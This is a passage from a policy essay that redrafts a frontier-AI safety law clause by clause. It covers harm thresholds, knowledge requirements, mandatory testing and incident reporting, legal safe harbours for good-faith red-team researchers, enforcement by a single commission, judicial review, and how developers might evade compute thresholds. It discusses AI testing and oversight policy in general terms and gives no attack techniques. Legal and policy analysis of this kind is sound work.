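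Numerical harm thresholds are political choices. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, uses a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The act covers the same 15 developers, but officials can't use it against a chatbot that gives offensive answers or bad medical advice. They also can't use it over the individual deaths in Florida's complaint against OpenAI, which remain a matter for general law. Officials can still argue about how likely a disaster must be, since any capable model carries some chance of one.

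### 4. Require a state of mind

> A developer violates this act only if it knows of the risk or consciously ignores strong evidence of it.

Florida can penalise a company that merely "should have known" its conduct was unfair. The redraft requires a more culpable state of mind, and applies that requirement to the danger rather than the release. Every developer releases its models intentionally, so a requirement that covered only the release would protect no developer, much like the intent requirement in *Van Buren*.

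The duty still covers all 15 developers, but only those that had some warning can be liable. Officials can still choose whom to pursue by choosing which engineer's worried email to cite as the warning. The requirement also gives developers a reason not to test their systems, because a developer that runs no tests has no results it can be accused of ignoring.

### 5. Turn outcomes into checkable duties

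> Before releasing a model, or testing one that can reach the internet, a developer shall test it for the three listed harms, publish the results without sensitive security details, and have an independent assessor confirm that the developer ran the tests. The developer shall report within 15 days any incident in which a model gets past a security control. Each missed duty counts as one violation per model.

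A developer that skips a test now pays a penalty whether or not it knew of any danger. A second, larger penalty applies only if the developer goes ahead despite a known risk. The last sentence specifies how to count violations, which SB 53 did not do.

SB 1047 would have required developers to get a yearly outside audit, keep the full report for five years after withdrawing the model, and show it to the attorney general on request. California has since passed a weaker measure, SB 813, which takes effect in January. The California Senate describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations.

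In November 2026 Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). This would address the complaint that companies write their own rules under SB 53. But without a threshold, the eventual bill would bring all 2,000 developers back into scope.

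The redraft applies these duties to the same 15 developers. Officials must still judge how thorough a test has to be, since a company could comply with an easy one. The standards agency could reduce this problem by publishing minimum test methods.

### 6. Add safe harbours for research and good-faith testing

> A university that trains a model only for research is not a developer. A developer shall not sue a person who tests its model in good faith, or close that person's account, if the person avoids foreseeable harm and promptly reports dangerous flaws. A court decides whether a tester has met these conditions.

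New York's frontier law has a similar exemption for universities. If one of the 15 developers is a university, 14 remain.

The protection for testers draws on a proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They examined the policies of seven AI companies and knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. None of the seven companies gave outside testers comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. It is less clear how much research the lack of protection prevented, because the evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that these left out people who had been too worried to start.

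Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to make two voluntary promises. First, a company would not sue over good-faith research, would waive conflicting terms of use, and would treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That last commitment matters because a state legislature cannot change the federal law, but a computer's owner can authorise access. Second, the company would keep researchers' accounts open, offer independent review of requests for access, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised. Researchers would leave other people's data alone and usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it.

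The paper's most important condition was that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy has a similar weakness, because the department decides who qualifies. A company's promise also does not change criminal law, and some images are illegal to generate whatever the reason.

After reading an early draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic safety research, though the exact scope remained unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), noting that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In 2025 California's expert panel on frontier AI also recommended a safe harbour for outside evaluators, as reported in The Verge's *California is trying to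 regulate its AI giants — again*.

HackerOne (2026), a private company that runs programmes paying researchers to find flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing on January 20. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The safe harbour is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its testing network. A statute would protect researchers whom a company had not selected.

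Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to build a shared form that can send one report to several recipients. The act could treat a report on that form as sufficient.

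Protecting developers from liability is much riskier than protecting testers. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, warn against safe harbours that limit ordinary injury claims while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. The Illinois bill offers such a safe harbour to developers that publish safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. The redraft does not, so an injured person could still sue a developer that had passed every test. Judges would decide what counts as good faith, which is the only discretion left in this step.

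### 7. Name one enforcer, separate from procurement and politics

> Only the AI Safety Commission may enforce this act. Its five members serve staggered six-year terms. Nobody who has bought AI systems for the government in the past two years, or negotiated such a purchase, may take part in an enforcement decision.

From this step on, the redraft covers the same 14 developers and changes only how officials may treat them. The step responds to Emil Michael's dual role in 2026, when he wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic while negotiating the company's contract.

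A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department can act quickly and has access to intelligence, but its head and both officials it must consult answer to the president.

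A single commission can still be lenient with companies it favors, and no other body could enforce the act instead. The act could therefore require the commission to answer public complaints in writing, including those from watchdogs such as the Midas Project.

### 8. Require notice, time to cure and written reasons

> Before seeking a penalty, the commission shall tell the developer in writing which duty it violated, explain how it treated other developers that violated the same duty, and allow 30 days to comply. A developer gets the 30 days only for its first violation of each duty, and never for a knowing violation.

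Anthropic received notice of its designation the day after Pete Hegseth signed it. Under this step, the company could have responded before he signed it. The explanation about other developers would also give a company the comparison that the defendants in *Armstrong* needed but could not get.

If developers always had time to fix a violation before being penalized, they could ignore each duty until somebody noticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a better incentive, which is to reduce or waive penalties for companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. Serious or bad-faith violations would not qualify.

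The commission can still decide whether a violation was knowing, and it needs a way to act immediately when 30 days is too long to wait. Newsom's recommendations include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the recommendations' detailed guidance on this power, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

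### 9. Bar viewpoint as a ground

> The commission shall not base any decision on a developer's opinions, its political connections or the viewpoint of its model's answers.

Missouri's inquiry into how chatbots ranked presidents would fail this test. The commission could still use factual statements as evidence, such as a developer's false claim to have run a test.

This rule leaves officials more discretion than it appears to, because they can hide their motives. Hegseth and Michael put many of theirs in writing, but a more careful official would not. The comparison in step 8 helps because an official who hides a motive still has to explain why a friendlier company was treated differently.

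### 10. Provide prompt judicial review

> A developer may appeal any order to a court, which shall rule within 30 days and decide for itself what this act means. An emergency order to stop a model lapses after 10 days unless a judge extends it.

Philip Karn could not get a court to review the classification of his encryption disk because Congress had barred such review. More recently, a Commerce Department letter kept Anthropic's Fable model offline for over two weeks without any ruling on whether the letter was lawful.

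Court deadlines matter more as agencies speed up. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom plans an executive order to help California's agencies implement new AI rules faster. The ten-day court deadline preserves the commission's discretion over emergencies only for that period. However, ten days may be too short to examine a model properly, and a judge who understands little of the evidence might put a dangerous one back online.

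### 11. Publish enforcement data

> Each year the commission shall publish, for each developer by name, the complaints it received, the inspections it made, the violations it found, and the warnings and penalties it issued.

Under the 2026 act, Colorado's attorney general will have to publish only totals. With 14 developers, totals would hide the most useful information. Suppose five developers file late incident reports, and the commission penalises one and warns four. With a list of names, readers could see immediately whether the penalised developer was also the commission's loudest critic. Sylvia Gonzalez's lawyers had to search a decade of county records to make a similar point.

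The commission's public list has to include the complaints it receives and the inspections it carries out, as well as the penalties it imposes, because the commission can avoid recording a violation by not looking for one. It should withhold details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

### 12. Add a review date

> In the fifth year, the commission shall publish a review of whom the act has covered, what it has cost and what it has prevented, and the legislature shall hold a public hearing on it.

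For 25 years Congress expanded the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act without hearing a witness criticise its scope. A hearing does not guarantee change, since legislators can still choose not to act. Instead of relying on hearings, they could make a law expire unless they renew it. But opponents could then end the law by delaying a vote, which is easy for companies with large lobbies.

### Who should update the threshold

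The power to change the threshold in step 2 exists because technical definitions go out of date. According to the LawAI paper, US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years.

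A legislature has the best claim to decide whom a law covers, but it acts slowly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the definition of covered models to keep changing so that it includes only the relatively few whose capabilities justify exceptional rules. The EU lets its enforcer make such changes, while SB 53 leaves them to the legislature.

In LawAI's comments, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo prefer giving an agency limited freedom to update definitions. Legislators would set review dates, specify the evidence the agency must consider, give it enough expert staff, and state the law's purpose. A purpose clause could, for example, restrict updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that materially increase a named risk. SB 1047's final text limited updates to inflation adjustments only for its cost floor, although they criticize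 it for allowing no other updates at all.

The redraft gives the power to a standards agency that brings no cases, and it caps the size of each change. The cap makes the law more predictable, but the law may fall behind the technology. At the rate of progress assumed in the discussion of SB 1047, a developer three years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 3.7 × 10^24. Halving the threshold three times would lower it only to 1.25 × 10^25, which is still more than three times too high. A looser cap would let the threshold keep up better, but it would also let the agency extend the law to more companies in one step.

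Even a capped power gives the agency some choice of targets. If exactly one company has trained a model with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, halving the threshold affects that company alone. Public comment and a stated purpose make it harder to single out a company for a bad reason, but they can't rule it out.

Congress would face extra legal limits if it wrote a federal version. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The LawAI paper gives the example of a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that motors above one horsepower were not small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but today it would probably choose the reading it found more persuasive. A statute can avoid this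 dispute by expressly telling an agency to define the term. But if it gives the agency very wide freedom, a court might find that Congress had handed over too important a decision with too little guidance. The redraft's power to halve or double one number would be fairly safe on both points, but it would not let the agency replace compute with a better measure.

### Rules and standards

The original clause is a standard, and the duties in step 5 are rules. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content a legislature or agency works out before people act, from standards, whose content a court works out afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use because each company has to predict what a court will decide and each court has to decide it.

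Suppose the testing rules cost $5 million to develop and a "take reasonable care" standard costs $1 million to write. Suppose also that each decision to release a model costs $50,000 in legal advice and disputes under the rules and $250,000 under the standard. The rules save $200,000 per decision, so they make up the extra $4 million after 20 decisions. If each of the 14 developers releases two models a year, they make 28 decisions, and the rules become cheaper within the first year.

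If the rules go out of date and each rewrite costs $4 million, rules that are rewritten once a year still save $5.6 million for every $4 million spent. Rules that are rewritten every six months save only $2.8 million per rewrite, so the standard is cheaper. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how often people have to apply the law and how long the rules last. Developers have to apply it when they decide whether to release a model, which happens much more often than a model causes a disaster, so the rarity of catastrophes doesn't by itself favour a standard.

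Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can look up cheaply than a standard that a court will explain after they have acted. This matters a good deal for the harms in step 3, because a court that explains reasonable care after 50 people have died cannot prevent those deaths.

Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, with different tests for models that write code and models that design proteins. Critics often complain that rules cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. More detail reduces both problems, but a detailed rule takes more work to write and becomes outdated sooner.

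### Gaming and proof

A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay just under the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo think a training compute threshold is hard to evade this way, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. They accept that distilling a large model into a small one is a real difficulty. The act could add the large model's training compute to the small one's total when the same company trained both. This would be harder when the large model belongs to a competitor, because the company training the small model may not know how much compute the large one used. Legislators could forbid any arrangement meant to avoid the act, but officials would then have to judge motives again. The objection that developers can evade the threshold largely stands, and it gets stronger as the threshold ages.

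Proving intent is less of a problem here because the commission can penalise a missing test or a late report without proving what the developer knew. For the larger penalty, the required test results are evidence of what the developer knew. Employees may still become more careful about what they put in writing, which would harm both safety and enforcement.

### Older and broader laws

A narrow AI law does not stop officials from using broader laws. California already had SB 53 when Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The redraft gives the AI Safety Commission sole power to enforce the new act, but the attorney general could still bring the same suit under the older laws.

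Legislators could bar other state officials from suing over conduct that the act regulates. That would protect developers from selective use of vague terms, but leave the state without a remedy whenever the act turned out to have a gap, as SB 53 did in July 2026. A compromise would require the attorney general to take a complaint to the commission first, and allow a suit under general law only if the commission declined to act within 60 days. The attorney general would keep the broad power but have to show why the act's narrower one was not enough.

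No state can do even this much about federal officials. None of the 12 steps would have prevented the Commerce Department's letter about Fable or the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, because both relied on federal statutes unrelated to AI safety duties. The objection is fully correct here, and only Congress can answer it, by amending those older statutes. Replacing "any person" with "an adversary" in section 4713, the broader of the two supply chain laws, would protect an American company from exclusion over a contract dispute much better than any wording in an AI safety act would.
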